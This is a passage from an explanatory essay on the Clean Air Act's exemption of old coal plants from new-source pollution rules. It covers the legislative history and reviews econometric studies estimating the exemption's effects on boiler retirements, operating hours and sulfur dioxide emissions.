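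But there is less evidence of an actual bargain over old plants than this might suggest. In 1967 the Johnson administration proposed national emission standards for both new and existing plants. Muskie himself opposed them, arguing that uniform limits would often be too weak to make the air healthy in the most polluted areas. In its report on the 1970 bill, the Senate committee said that existing sources should meet the standard of the law "or be closed down". Legislators who were afraid to burden old plants would be unlikely to have written that. They seem to have expected another part of the Act to control pollution from those plants.

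Jack Lienke cites the Clean Water Act of 1972 as proof that Congress could regulate existing polluters directly. The Act set national standards for them that were mild at first and much closer to the new-source standards seven years later. Oren considers the comparison misleading because existing dischargers were already subject to a federal permit programme, and Congress had tried basing rules on water quality and failed. A 1967 law based on regional air quality standards had also failed, but Oren attributes that to federal and state inaction. With water, regulators had found it hard to relate water quality to particular discharges.

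The influence of coal interests is easier to see in the 1977 amendments, where it shaped the rule for new plants. Producers of high-sulfur coal feared that new plants would buy low-sulfur coal. They and environmentalists persuaded Congress to require control equipment on new plants whatever coal they burned. Oren cites Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), whose subtitle describes the Act as a multibillion-dollar bail-out for those producers. This weakens the political defence, because the exemption did most to prolong the lives of old plants when new plants were expensive, and regional politics had helped to make new plants expensive.

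In 1990 Congress passed a law that made old plants pay for their sulfur dioxide. William Rosenberg, then head of EPA's air office, recalled that Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia offered to win over the coal interests in return for a $5 billion programme of clean coal research. By Rosenberg's account, the bill already had two-thirds support, so the deal enlarged the majority but wasn't needed for passage. Still, it shows that a government can offer something other than an exemption. Nobody can say whether money would have been enough in 1970, when the science was weaker and scrubbers were less proven.

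Other fields supply better evidence that favouring existing users can make agreement possible. In *Grandfathering* (2019), Damon, Cole and colleagues examine cases ranging from long-lived common-property systems to climate negotiations. They find that the practice removes the incentive to cut pollution ahead of a rule, but can be the only way to get the parties to negotiate. In *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management* (2010), Libecap, Anderson and Arnason argue that giving fishing rights to existing fishers raises the expected return on investment and encourages collective action.

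In these settings, "grandfathering" often means allocating rights by past use, which is different from exempting old users. A fisher with a fixed share of a limited catch gains if the stock recovers, but the owner of an exempt coal plant had no comparable stake in cleaner air. Before 1990, there was also no national cap on these plants' total emissions.

### Leaving old plants to the states

Leon Billings, Muskie's longtime chief of staff, told Revesz that Congress did not think it was exempting old plants from pollution control. It expected states to control those plants through their plans for meeting the national air quality standards.

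On Oren's account, the separate national standards for new plants were instead meant to keep lenient states from attracting new factories. Officials in the Nixon administration warned that strict limits in polluted areas would send those factories to places where the air was clean enough for states to be lenient. National standards were unnecessary for existing plants, whose locations were already set.

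Early state plans in Ohio, Indiana and Missouri called for large cuts at some existing plants, even though all three states relied heavily on coal. Indiana's original limit near the Kentucky border was 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu, the same as EPA then required of new plants. But after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, many states abandoned their ambitious targets, and Congress tried to move power plants from oil to coal.

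Lienke adds that states often lacked the money or the will to enforce their limits. When states sued plants that missed their deadlines, courts extended the deadlines instead of penalizing the plants. In 2010, about 40% of Americans still lived in an area that violated at least one national standard, although power plants were only one of the causes.

Many owners met the standards by building taller stacks. The standards apply to air near the ground, and gas from a taller stack spreads out further before it gets there. In the simplest textbook model, doubling the effective release height cuts the peak ground-level concentration to about a quarter. The plant emits as much as before, but more of the pollution comes down in another state. Congress restricted the practice in 1977, which led to years of litigation, and owners who had already built tall stacks never had to take them down.

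Downwind states had little recourse. Sulfur dioxide from the Midwest turned into fine particles on its way to the Northeast, where states had no power over the plants responsible. A "good neighbor" provision, added in 1977, bars sources in one state from contributing significantly to another's violations, but Lienke says EPA did not use it until 1996. Until then, a downwind state had to prove that a particular distant plant was preventing it from meeting a standard, which was rarely possible with the models of the time.

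Oren doesn't dispute most of this, and calls Revesz and Lienke "almost certainly right" that the exemption kept old plants running. But he objects to their blaming the Congress of 1970. At the time, oil was displacing coal, and utilities expected nuclear power to replace much of the remaining coal. Industry considered scrubbers infeasible. Scientists argued about acid rain well into the 1980s, and EPA did not think it had the evidence to regulate sulfate particles until the late 1990s. The requirement that made new plants so costly came in 1977.

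He also doubts that direct standards for old plants would have worked much better. In 1972 the Clean Water Act required EPA to mandate the best available technology for power plants' cooling-water intakes, which kill fish and other marine life. EPA did not issue the standards until 2004, and utilities that could delay them that long could presumably have delayed air standards for old plants too. Lienke, however, regards the same Act's discharge standards for existing polluters as very effective.

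Oren's defence of Muskie is persuasive, but it mostly concerns what legislators could have known. It doesn't justify the division of labour, which relied on the states to control old plants. The states had no incentive to control sulfur dioxide that crossed their borders and, in practice, no means of doing so.

### How long an exemption should last

A plant five years from closure needs an exemption for only five years. Shavell's argument from past compliance also weakens as a plant ages, because old equipment needs more upkeep and new controls improve. In his $700,000 case, upkeep of just over $6,000 makes replacement worthwhile. He therefore thinks the Act should have limited how long the exemption lasted or required owners to present evidence for continuing it.

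He does defend some indefinite exemptions, such as letting a house 30 feet from the road stay there after a new zoning rule requires 50 feet. Moving the house will always be expensive, and the benefit will probably always be small. Old power plants differ because they become costlier to maintain, and the gain from cleaning them up or replacing them tends to grow.

Nash and Revesz argue that fairness cannot justify exemptions without significant limits. Revesz suggested protecting old plants for the remaining useful life they were expected to have when the law passed, not for the longer life the exemption gave them. This would have given owners the period they had planned for.

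The political argument could support an exemption of any length if the votes depended on it. But when Congress passed the Act in 1970, people already expected coal plants to last only about 30 years. If owners believed that, an exemption that ended at 30 years would have cost them little and probably would not have lost many votes.

The division of labour is the only one of these arguments that holds even if the exemption never ends, because a state could tighten an old plant's limits whenever local air quality required it. Rosenberg made a similar case for the Act as a whole. He said that, carbon dioxide aside, it had worked very well with the exemption in place, because Congress and EPA added controls as they needed them. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, was less impressed by the pace. Bumpers had predicted that many of the old plants would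 be gone by 2025, and Doniger pointed out that this would be 55 years after the Act.

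## Whether the exemption kept old coal boilers running longer

Many coal boilers have outlasted the 30 years that Congress expected, but that doesn't prove the exemption was the reason. To measure its effect, researchers have to estimate when the same boilers would have closed without it. In the most detailed attempt, published in 2025, Bialek and colleagues estimate that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in any given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and that exempt boilers ran about 1,150 more hours a year. In an earlier draft of the study, from 2022, the estimates were 1.5 percentage points and 787 hours.

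### What a lower retirement rate means over decades

The published drop of 2.4 percentage points is a 60% reduction only if the starting rate was 4% a year. This most naturally means that exempt boilers would have retired at 4% a year without the exemption and retired at 1.6% with it. The retirement records fit this reading. The dataset that Bialek and colleagues described in 2022 contains 542 retirements over 35,297 boiler-years (one boiler observed for one year), or about 1.5% a year, which is less than half the rate it would show if 4% were the average for the whole sample.

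The draft reported a larger percentage reduction, 84%, but from a smaller effect, 1.5 percentage points. The researchers got 84% by dividing those 1.5 points by the sample's average retirement rate of about 1.8%, which the exemption had already lowered. Without the exemption, the rate would have been about 3.3%, so a drop of 1.5 points is a reduction of about 45%.

A difference of 2.4 points a year adds up. If each rate stayed constant, this many of 100 boilers would still be open:

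| Years later | Without the exemption (4% retire each year) | With it (1.6% retire each year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 66 | 85 |
| 20 | 44 | 72 |
| 30 | 29 | 62 |
| 40 | 20 | 52 |

Half the boilers close within 17 years at the higher rate and within 43 years at the lower one. Real boilers retire faster as they age, so the table shows the scale of the effect but doesn't forecast what would happen to any particular group. Even without the exemption, 29 of the 100 boilers would still be running after 30 years, so the exemption could explain much of the boilers' long life but not all of it.

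The extra hours per year add about as much operating time as the extra years in service. Exempt boilers in the draft's data ran 6,072 hours a year on average, so 1,150 extra hours would be 23% more than they would otherwise have run. Over 20 years, the lower retirement rate adds 24% to the number of boiler-years in service. Together, the two effects raise total operating hours by about half.

### How the researchers compared boilers

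The 2022 dataset follows 1,238 coal boilers at 429 plants from 1985 to 2017, using annual surveys by the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency. Bialek and colleagues counted a boiler as retired if its owner listed it as retired and never changed that, or if it disappeared from the survey. The data on operating hours start in 1995 and come from monitors that EPA requires on units above 25 megawatts.

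Federal records of which boilers were exempt were incomplete and contradictory. The exemption depended on when construction began, but the surveys gave the date a boiler entered service, which was often years later. The researchers assumed that large utility boilers starting up after 1988 were not exempt. For those that started up between 1981 and 1988, they searched news reports, asked state environmental departments and in some cases contacted the plants.

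They also built a dataset of state sulfur limits, which earlier studies had left out. They compared EPA summaries from the 1970s with state codes from the 2000s and with current codes. If all three listed the same limit, they assumed it had not changed in between. If not, they looked for the date of the change.

The draft left out California, Maine, Ohio and Pennsylvania because their rules were too complex or followed boundaries other than county lines. Leaving out Ohio weakened the draft, since the state relied so heavily on coal. For the published study, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) matched plants in Pennsylvania and Maine to their air quality regions by hand, as their replication files show.

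Owners are most likely to pay for an upgrade big enough to end a boiler's exemption when they expect to run the boiler for a long time. Moving upgraded boilers out of the exempt group would therefore leave it with a larger share of boilers with short expected lives, so the researchers classified every boiler by its original status. They still counted as exempt the 275 boilers that lost their exemption through investigations and settlements between 1999 and 2015. Counting them as exempt probably makes the estimated effect smaller than the effect of keeping the exemption throughout.

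The researchers then used a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one characteristic when others are held fixed. Leaving out some terms, theirs was

*y = b₁E + b₂(E × S) + b₃(E × N) + b₄(E × L) + controls*

Here *y* is the outcome, such as whether the boiler survived the year or how many hours it ran. *E* is 1 for an exempt boiler and 0 for any other. *S* is the boiler's size, *N* is 1 if its county fails the national sulfur dioxide standard, and *L* is the strictness of the tightest other sulfur limit it faces, either the state's or the federal 1.2-pound limit. The exemption's effect can therefore differ between boilers, and the headline figures are averages.

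The analysis controls for the boiler's age, growth in electricity demand, the price of gas relative to coal, and the state's gas, wind and solar capacity. It also controls for fixed differences between states and between types of owner, and for anything that affected all boilers in a particular year. Finally, it accounts for the price of sulfur dioxide allowances, which adds more to an owner's costs if the boiler burns high-sulfur coal.

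An owner who plans to close a boiler soon may switch to lower-sulfur coal to avoid buying a scrubber, so the coal's sulfur content can result from the retirement decision. The researchers therefore replaced the actual sulfur content of each boiler's coal with a prediction based on the coal mined nearby, which the owner cannot choose. Economists call this method instrumental variables. For the published version, Bialek-Gregory and colleagues used maps of railways and shipping routes to measure each plant's distance from low-sulfur coal.

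### How far to trust the comparison

Before any adjustment, the data point the other way. Exempt boilers ran less and retired more often, as the draft's averages show:

| | Exempt | Not exempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of boilers | 1,030 | 192 |
| Average year of entry into service | 1963 | 1993 |
| Average age during the study | 37 | 12 |
| Average capacity | 251 MW | 497 MW |
| Average hours a year | 6,072 | 7,104 |
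| Share that retired | 51% | 14% |

It is no surprise that the grandfathered boilers ran fewer hours, since they are 25 years older and half the size. But this means that the regression's finding that they ran more depends mostly on its adjustments. The raw difference is about 1,030 fewer hours a year and the adjusted one is 1,150 more, so the adjustments for age, size and the other controls account for a gap of roughly 2,200 hours.

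Bialek and colleagues argue that any remaining bias probably makes the effect look too small. Coal boilers became more efficient over time, so newer ones should last longer regardless of the law. If the older, exempt boilers still survive better than the controls predict, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

The adjustment for age could also create a bias in the opposite direction. In the draft's main regression, each extra year of age changes the chance of retirement by the same amount. Suppose the exemption had no effect, no boiler retired before age 30, and the yearly retirement rate then rose by 0.2 percentage points with each year of age. A straight line fitted mostly to the older boilers would predict a retirement rate below zero for a 12-year-old boiler. Young boilers with scrubbers would then seem to retire too often for their age, and old exempt boilers too seldom. With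 ages like those in the table, the regression estimate would wrongly show that the exemption had cut retirements by between one and two points a year.

The treatment of age is therefore the most important check on the survival result. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues ran regressions with a non-linear age effect for the published version and still conclude that the exemption had strong effects.

The draft also has some evidence that doesn't depend on the age adjustment. The share of boilers that survived to 2014 rises steadily from the oldest boilers to those that entered service between 1973 and 1982, most of which were exempt. It then dips slightly for boilers from 1983 to 1992, most of which were not. A boiler ten years younger should be more likely to have survived, so the dip suggests that something was shortening the lives of the newer boilers or prolonging those of the older ones, though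 this compares only raw averages.

Scrubbers could produce that dip in two ways. They cost money to run, which is the economic effect critics of the exemption have in mind. They also use corrosive chemicals that can shorten a boiler's life, according to a federal report that Bialek and colleagues cite. Some of the gap in retirement rates may therefore come from physical wear. That part would still result from exempting old boilers from the scrubber requirement, but it would have little to do with how owners compare an old plant with its replacement.

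The ideal test would compare boilers built just before the cutoff with those built just after it. The researchers tried this with 416 boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, but too few had retired to estimate an effect on survival. The survival result therefore comes from comparing boilers of very different ages.

The estimated effect on operating hours is much weaker in the restricted sample. In the simplest regression, which gives a single effect for all exempt boilers, the estimate is 833 extra hours a year in the full sample and 45 fewer hours in the restricted sample, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the preferred version, the estimated effect on a 500-megawatt boiler in a county with clean air, before any deduction for other sulfur limits, falls from about 1,560 hours in the full sample to about 240 in the restricted one.

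Misclassified boilers may explain part of the drop. Construction dates are least certain near the cutoff, and putting some boilers in the wrong group makes the two groups look more alike. The full sample may also exaggerate the effect on hours because of differences between old and new boilers that the controls miss.

A second check was more reassuring about the average effect, which was less sensitive to how boilers were classified than the effect on particular kinds of boiler. The researchers reclassified every boiler that entered service after the new rules as non-exempt, even if construction had begun earlier. In the simplest version, the effect on yearly survival went from 0.86 points to 0.94, and the effect on hours fell from 833 to 682. The estimates for the smallest boilers with no other sulfur limits fell sharply, from 3.2 points to 1.2 and from about 2,530 hours to about 610.

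The estimated effect on survival varies with the choice of regression, from 0.86 percentage points in the draft's simplest version to 1.5 in its preferred one and 2.4 in the published study. Even the smallest estimate is substantial. At an observed retirement rate of 1.6%, it would mean that about 35% fewer boilers retired each year.

The estimate of 1,150 hours may also overstate the increase at exempt boilers, because it is the difference between exempt and regulated boilers. Demand for electricity is roughly fixed in a given year, so when an exempt boiler runs longer, some other plant runs less. If that plant is a regulated boiler with a scrubber, the gap between the two groups grows by more than the exempt boiler gained. For example, if one gains 500 hours and the other loses 500, the gap grows by 1,000 hours. The published study includes a check for spillovers of this general kind.

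On balance, the exemption probably kept boilers open longer. The raw pattern by construction date suggests this, the survival effect remains after the change in classification, and owners avoided large costs. An EPA estimate the researchers cite put pollution control at 23–31% of a regulated unit's annual generating costs. The exact figure of 60% is less certain, and the figure for hours is less certain still.

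### Where and when the exemption mattered most

In the draft's estimates, the effect varied mostly as the retirement formula predicts. The advantage was greatest for the smallest boilers that were in counties meeting the sulfur dioxide standard and faced no other sulfur limit. The exemption raised these boilers' chance of surviving another year by 3.2 percentage points and their operating time by over 2,500 hours a year, or more than 100 days.

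Stricter state limits reduced both effects, as the theory predicts. The same limits had almost no effect on boilers already subject to New Source Review. This makes it less likely that the result reflects strict states being hostile to coal in ways the study didn't measure, since that hostility should have affected those boilers too.

In nonattainment counties, the advantage was about 1,900 hours smaller, and the survival advantage was 4.9 points smaller. That reduction is larger than the whole survival advantage of a small boiler elsewhere, which would mean that the exemption shortened the lives of small boilers in these counties. This is hard to believe, and the estimate rests on very few non-exempt boilers. On average, only about 1% of them, the equivalent of two boilers, were in nonattainment counties. A smaller advantage there is still plausible, because states were under pressure to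 clean up these counties and the dirtiest old boilers were the obvious targets. Owners may also have cut emissions voluntarily to avoid attention.

Grandfathered boilers' advantage in operating hours shrank by about 190 hours a year for each additional 100 megawatts of capacity. Large boilers already run most of the time, which leaves little room for an increase. The survival advantage also seems to shrink with size, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that size makes no difference. Because large boilers produce most of the electricity, the average effect per boiler may overstate the effect per megawatt.

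The main estimates cover boilers owned by investor-owned utilities and by commercial and industrial owners. Adding boilers that belong to cities, states and other owners reduces the basic effect on hours by almost half and the effect on survival by about a third. Public owners may care less about profit, but it was also harder to tell which of their boilers were exempt.

The earlier *Capacity Utilization and New Source Bias* (Stanton 1993) found that power plants subject to the new-source rules ran less than exempt ones. Stavins cites it as evidence that utilities turned down their scrubbed units when demand was low. In the boiler study, however, exempt boilers' extra running time was spread evenly over the day, at about 16 minutes in every hour for the smallest boilers with no other limits. This suggests that exempt boilers had a general cost advantage. The electricity a scrubber uses doesn't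 seem to fully explain that advantage, because exempt boilers delivered only about 0.2 percentage points more of their output to the grid than regulated boilers of the same age and size.

The exemption's effect on operating hours was around 1,000 a year until about 2010 and then became statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its effect on survival remained statistically significant after 2010 but fluctuated much more. Gas prices had fallen and EPA was announcing new rules for coal plants, so exempt boilers faced stronger competition and escaping the old rule was worth less. The average of 2.4 points covers decades in which conditions changed a good deal, so it is a poor guide to the value of an exemption in 2015.

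### Whether expensive new plants delayed replacement

In the boiler study, Bialek and colleagues compare exempt boilers with boilers that must have scrubbers, and their counterfactual is a world in which every boiler faced the same rule. They don't directly test whether exempt plants lasted longer than they would have with no regulation. In the earlier retirement example, the old plant closes in year 40 when the rule covers only new plants, in year 30 with no rule, and in year 27 if the old plant needs a scrubber too. The study's comparison corresponds to the gap between years 40 and 27.

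Critics argue that owners keep old plants running between years 30 and 40 mainly because new ones are so expensive. That expense affects anyone thinking of replacing a boiler, including the owner of a ten-year-old boiler with a scrubber, so comparing exempt boilers with regulated ones largely misses its effect. Other studies come closer to measuring it.

Maloney and Brady (1988), in *Capital Turnover and Marketable Pollution Rights*, compared power plants over time and between states. Stavins reports that they found less investment in new plants where air quality regulation was stricter, and concluded that regulation had delayed retirements. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, used other data and estimated that environmental regulation raised the age of plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. An increase of that size would make a fleet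 with an average age of 20 years more than four years older.

Both studies are often cited as evidence that the exemption delayed retirements, and their results fit that claim, but neither isolates the exemption's effect. According to Bialek and colleagues, both studies measured the strictness of regulation by how much a state's air quality agency spent. The federal exemption was the same in every state, so it cannot explain differences between them. A large agency budget might mean tough enforcement against new plants, which would delay replacement, or against old ones, which should speed it up. States with many old, dirty plants might also spend more because of those plants.

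Heutel modelled an owner's yearly choices about whether to replace a boiler and with what type, whether to add a scrubber, whether to buy cleaner coal, and how much fuel to burn. He set the model's values so that its simulated boilers resembled the real ones in data covering about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. In 1985, 87% of the boilers were exempt from the performance standards. He could then change the rules in the model and see how the simulated owners responded.

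In the simulation, a stricter standard for new boilers led owners to scrap fewer exempt ones, and a looser standard led them to build more new ones. This directly supports the mechanism, and unlike the boiler study, the simulation covers the effect of making new plants more expensive.

The direction of the result depends heavily on the model's assumption that scrapping a boiler always forfeits the exemption. The data are used to estimate the strength of the response. Heutel's model also assumes that owners cannot close a boiler without replacing it. That was reasonable for growing utilities in the 1980s but fits less well after 2010, when cheap gas was pushing coal plants out of the market. The model treats the standards as a tax on emissions per unit of fuel and leaves out the permit process, whose delays and offsets would have discouraged replacement further.

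In court records, a Duke Energy representative admitted that by the late 1980s some of the company's exempt plants had deteriorated so badly that they were often or always out of service. Such plants would normally have been scrapped. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke instead replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit, according to a legal article that Bialek and colleagues cite. Duke's decisions show that an owner might spend heavily to keep a worn-out exempt plant, but not how common this was.

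Evidence from other countries is similar. Bialek and colleagues report that Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues (2020), in *Vintage Differentiated Regulations and Plant Survival*, studied a panel of countries and found that coal-fired plants retired at a significantly higher age where the rules for old and new plants differed more. Comparing countries is useful because every coal plant in the United States faced the same federal cutoff. But countries that protect old plants from pollution rules may also protect them in other ways, for example to save mining jobs.

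The evidence from manufacturing is mixed. Levinson (1999), in *Grandfather Regulations, New Source Bias, and State Air Toxics Regulations*, compared commercial printers and paint manufacturers in states that exempted existing plants from their rules with those in states that did not. According to Heutel, Levinson found no significant difference in plant age between the two groups. This null result deserves attention because the comparison tests the effect of the exemption more directly than the early power plant studies do.

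But it doesn't contradict the findings for coal. The retirement formula predicts little delay if controls are cheap or equipment wears out quickly, which is more likely in a print shop than in a power station. Stavins reports that in organic chemicals, a more capital-intensive industry, Becker and Henderson (2000) found that exempting old plants raised their survival rates and kept some otherwise unprofitable operations in business. The strength of new source bias seems to depend heavily on the industry, and coal power has the features that make it strong.

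### The Act also cut output at older plants

*Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* (Clay, Jha and colleagues, 2021) is the most serious challenge to the idea that the exemption kept old boilers running longer, because it found that older plants did worse as a result of the Act. Clay, Jha and colleagues digitized annual records for virtually every fossil-fuel power plant in the United States. Their main sample contains 371 coal plants that opened before 1972, all of which predate the scrubber requirement.

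The researchers compared plants in nonattainment counties, where states had to press polluters to cut emissions, with plants in counties that met the standards. They measured how much each group changed from before the 1970 Act to after it, and used the difference between those changes to estimate the effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the groups to differ from the start, as long as they would have changed by the same amount without the Act. The researchers found no sign of diverging trends in the years before a county first fell into nonattainment.

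Nonattainment cut the plants' productivity by 16%. Productivity means the electricity a plant gets from its equipment, workers and fuel, and it doesn't subtract the harm done by pollution. Output also fell, but the plants needed nearly as many workers as before, and their equipment sat idle longer.

All of the damage occurred at plants built before 1963. For those built between 1963 and 1971, the effects were small and statistically insignificant. Clay and colleagues attribute this difference to an earlier Clean Air Act, passed in 1963, which first gave the federal government authority to control air pollution. The government hardly used that authority, but the law gave utilities reason to expect more regulation. Plants built afterwards had taller stacks, and utilities were less likely to put them in counties with a pollution monitor.

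The damage was about the same for plants built before 1955 as for those built from 1955 to 1962, then dropped close to zero for later plants. That pattern fits a sudden change in expectations. If utilities had been planning further ahead with each new plant, the damage should have shrunk gradually from the oldest plants to the newest. The pattern also means that utilities built many exempt plants knowing that rules might come, which weakens the argument that regulating those plants would have been an unfair surprise.

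The estimated effect shrinks rapidly towards zero if the data start after 1963. The researchers argue that utilities had already begun to adapt by the mid-1960s, which makes those years a misleading baseline. That is plausible given the other signs of anticipation, but a result that needs several decades of earlier data is also more exposed to slow changes that affected the two groups of counties differently.

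The study measures the effect of local pressure to clean up. It cannot measure the effect of the federal exemption, because old plants had it in both kinds of county, and whatever it did for all of them cancels out of the comparison. Its findings therefore don't contradict the idea that the Act kept old boilers running. Bialek and colleagues instead compare exempt boilers with regulated ones and treat nonattainment as changing the size of the gap between them.

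The two studies agree quite well on hours of use, even though they cover almost entirely different decades. The draft's estimates imply that an exempt boiler in a nonattainment county ran about 820 fewer hours a year than a similar one elsewhere, which matches the loss of output at older plants in the other study. An exempt boiler could run more than it would have with a scrubber and still run less than it would have in a cleaner county.

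Clay and colleagues also found that utilities mostly cut production at their older plants rather than closing them. Generating capacity at these plants stayed stable after 1972. Plants in nonattainment counties even tended to last longer than others, which the researchers consider consistent with the stricter rules for new plants. This is likely because New Source Review had stricter permit rules for nonattainment areas, which made existing plants there especially expensive to replace and gave owners good reason to keep them open, even if local rules limited how much they could run.

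The two studies still disagree about plant lifetimes. Clay and colleagues found that plants in nonattainment counties lasted longer, but in the boiler study, exempt boilers in nonattainment counties retired slightly more often than exempt boilers elsewhere, by about one percentage point a year. Differences between the studies could account for this. Clay and colleagues counted a county as nonattainment if it failed any of five standards, and the productivity loss came mainly from the ozone and nitrogen dioxide standards. The boiler study used only the sulfur dioxide standard. Its survival data also start in 1990, around when the other study ends, and many of the oldest plants had closed by then. The longer plant life that Clay and colleagues found is also only a correlation, without the before-and-after comparison behind the findings on output.

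New plants replaced most of the output that the older ones lost. Because the new plants were more productive, this shift offset about half of the productivity losses, leaving a net industry-wide loss of roughly 2%. In the earlier 2021 version, the figures were a third and 6%, and Clay and colleagues argued that the shift also counteracted the air pollution costs of exempting existing plants.

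## Whether the exemption raised total emissions, and at what cost

When an exempt boiler runs longer, total pollution rises only by the difference between its emissions and those of whatever would have run in its place. On this basis, Bialek and colleagues estimated in the 2022 draft of their boiler study that the exemption added about 1.5 million short tons (2,000 pounds each) of sulfur dioxide in 1998, the worst year in the calculation. That was about a third of what some 500 exempt boilers emitted that year. By 2017 the excess had fallen to around 0.5 million tons.

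These figures compare the real world with one in which every boiler had faced New Source Review since 1977, not with one in which the Act didn't exist. As in the earlier example of a single old plant, the exemption could have added a lot of pollution even if the Act as a whole reduced it.

### Where the extra sulfur dioxide came from

The draft's calculation starts from the assumption that coal boilers as a group must run a fixed number of hours each year, *T*. Exempt boilers run *H* of those hours and emit *I₀* per hour. Regulated boilers run the rest and emit *I₁* per hour. Total emissions are then

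*E = H × I₀ + (T − H) × I₁ = H × (I₀ − I₁) + T × I₁*

The exemption doesn't affect the last term, so it can raise emissions only by making exempt boilers run more hours in total or emit more in each hour. Total hours can rise because each boiler runs more or because more boilers stay open. With *N* exempt boilers running *h* hours each, the extra emissions are

*ΔE = (Δh × N + ΔN × h) × (I₀ − I₁) + H × ΔI₀*

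Here *Δh* is the extra hours per boiler, *ΔN* is the number of extra boilers still open, and *ΔI₀* is the increase in an exempt boiler's hourly emissions. Each extra hour at an exempt boiler replaces an hour at a regulated one, so it adds only the difference between their hourly emissions. Any increase in an exempt boiler's hourly emissions adds its full amount to the total.

Take an invented fleet of ten exempt boilers of 100 megawatts each, running 6,000 hours a year. Suppose each emits 4 pounds more per hour, for every megawatt of capacity, than a regulated boiler. The draft's average effects were 787 extra hours, 1.5 percentage points more survival and 2.05 more pounds per megawatt of capacity in each hour. They give the following excess in one year:

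| Source of the excess | Calculation | Short tons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More hours at each boiler | 787 hours × 1,000 MW × 4 lb | 1,570 |
| More boilers still open | 1.5% × 1,000 MW × 6,000 hours × 4 lb | 180 |
| Missing controls | 6,000 hours × 1,000 MW × 2.05 lb | 6,150 |
| Total | | 7,900 |

In this example, missing controls account for 78% of the total harm, which comes from old boilers that would have run anyway but do so without a scrubber. Critics of the exemption tend to emphasize how it changes owners' behaviour, which accounts for less of the harm.

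The effects on behaviour are larger in the published study, at 1,150 extra hours of operation and a 2.4 percentage point increase in survival. With those figures, the extra hours would add 2,300 tons of emissions and the higher survival rate about 290 tons. The lack of pollution controls would still add the most emissions if its effect stayed at 2.05 pounds.

The balance also depends on the 4-pound gap, which was probably wider in 1998. The exempt boilers in the draft's calculation emitted 5.2 million tons that year. If they were of average size and ran for average hours, they emitted roughly 14 pounds per megawatt-hour, compared with about 3.5 for the average regulated boiler in the sample. With a gap of 10 pounds, missing controls account for about 0.8 million tons, extra hours for 0.5 million and extra surviving boilers for 0.06 million. The sum of 1.3 million is close to the draft's total,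 but missing controls make up a smaller share of it, around 60%.

The increase in emissions from keeping boilers open looks trivial because it counts only the boilers that the exemption saved in a single year. Those boilers keep running, and the exemption saves more every year. At the draft's annual retirement rates, about seven of the ten boilers would still be open after 20 years with the exemption (1.8% retiring a year), compared with five without it (3.3%). The two extra boilers would add about 2,200 tons a year, more than all ten boilers added at the start by running extra hours.

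Fewer survivors had accumulated by 1998 than those constant rates suggest, because hardly any coal plants of any kind were closing. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality and Electricity* (2000) reports that owners retired only 2,063 megawatts of coal capacity between 1989 and 1998, out of about 300,000. Still, the draft's formula leaves out survivors from earlier years, so it probably understates this part of the excess by a growing amount.

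The formula also has a bias in the other direction. It applies the full 4-pound gap to the extra hours, though part of that gap exists because of the exemption, and then adds the emissions from missing controls over all hours, including the extra ones. In the invented fleet, this counts about 900 of the 7,900 tons twice.

### How firm the figure for missing controls is

The largest part of the excess, which comes from missing pollution controls, depends on the least stable estimate. In the draft's simplest regression, Bialek and colleagues found that the exemption raised emissions by 0.55 pounds per hour for each megawatt of capacity, compared with 2.05 pounds in their preferred version. With the lower figure, missing controls would add 1,650 tons in the invented fleet, about as much as the extra hours would.

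When the sample is restricted to boilers of similar age, from 1972 to 1994, the effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero in either the simplest regression or the preferred one. The simplest put exempt boilers 0.11 pounds below regulated ones. The preferred version put the smallest exempt boilers, in counties with clean air and with no other sulfur limit, 0.20 pounds above.

Most of the exempt boilers built shortly before the cutoff, unlike the oldest ones, had to meet the 1971 limit, so they already burned fairly clean coal. This is a good reason why they might differ little from boilers built after the cutoff. The missing effect therefore suggests that the youngest exempt boilers contributed little to the excess, but it doesn't show that exempting the oldest ones was harmless. The estimate for the oldest boilers still depends on comparisons between boilers built decades apart.

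Exempt boilers emitted an unadjusted average of 1.03 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu, compared with 0.35 for regulated boilers. Most of the data come from years when owners already had to hold allowances for their emissions. In slides for a 2023 talk, Bialek and colleagues adjusted for differences between the boilers and reported that the exemption roughly doubled the emission rate.

The effect was also smaller where other pressures to clean up were strong. In the draft's preferred estimates, the effect was about 2.8 pounds smaller in nonattainment counties and fell by 0.28 pounds for each additional 100 megawatts of capacity. Scrubbers cost less per ton at large boilers, so their owners had more reason to install them once each ton of sulfur dioxide had a price. EPA may also have been more likely to pursue large plants for unpermitted modifications, which would have given owners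 another reason to cut emissions.

The effect declined over the years as owners added scrubbers or lost the exemption, but the draft's totals apply the same average effect to every year. The totals therefore probably understate the excess emissions from missing controls in 1998 and overstate them in 2017. This may be why Bialek and colleagues reported that emissions from exempt boilers would have been up to 70% lower without the exemption, since the boilers' actual emissions had shrunk while the assumed effect per hour stayed the same.

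Two other studies used simulations rather than regressions to estimate how far emissions would fall if old plants had to clean up: *Grandfathering and Coal Plant Emissions*, by Ackerman, Biewald and colleagues (1999), and *Potential Emissions Reductions from Grandfathered Coal Power Plants in the United States*, by Cohan and Douglass (2011). Ackerman and Biewald had also worked on the Synapse study, which estimated a cut of about 75%.

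An engineering estimate of this kind can easily exceed the draft's because it assumes that old plants would emit as little as new ones. In the invented fleet, removing the full 4 pounds over 6,000 hours would cut emissions by 12,000 tons a year, compared with 7,900 from the formula. A 75% cut at the boilers in the draft's calculation would have reduced 1998 emissions by 3.9 million tons instead of 1.5 million.

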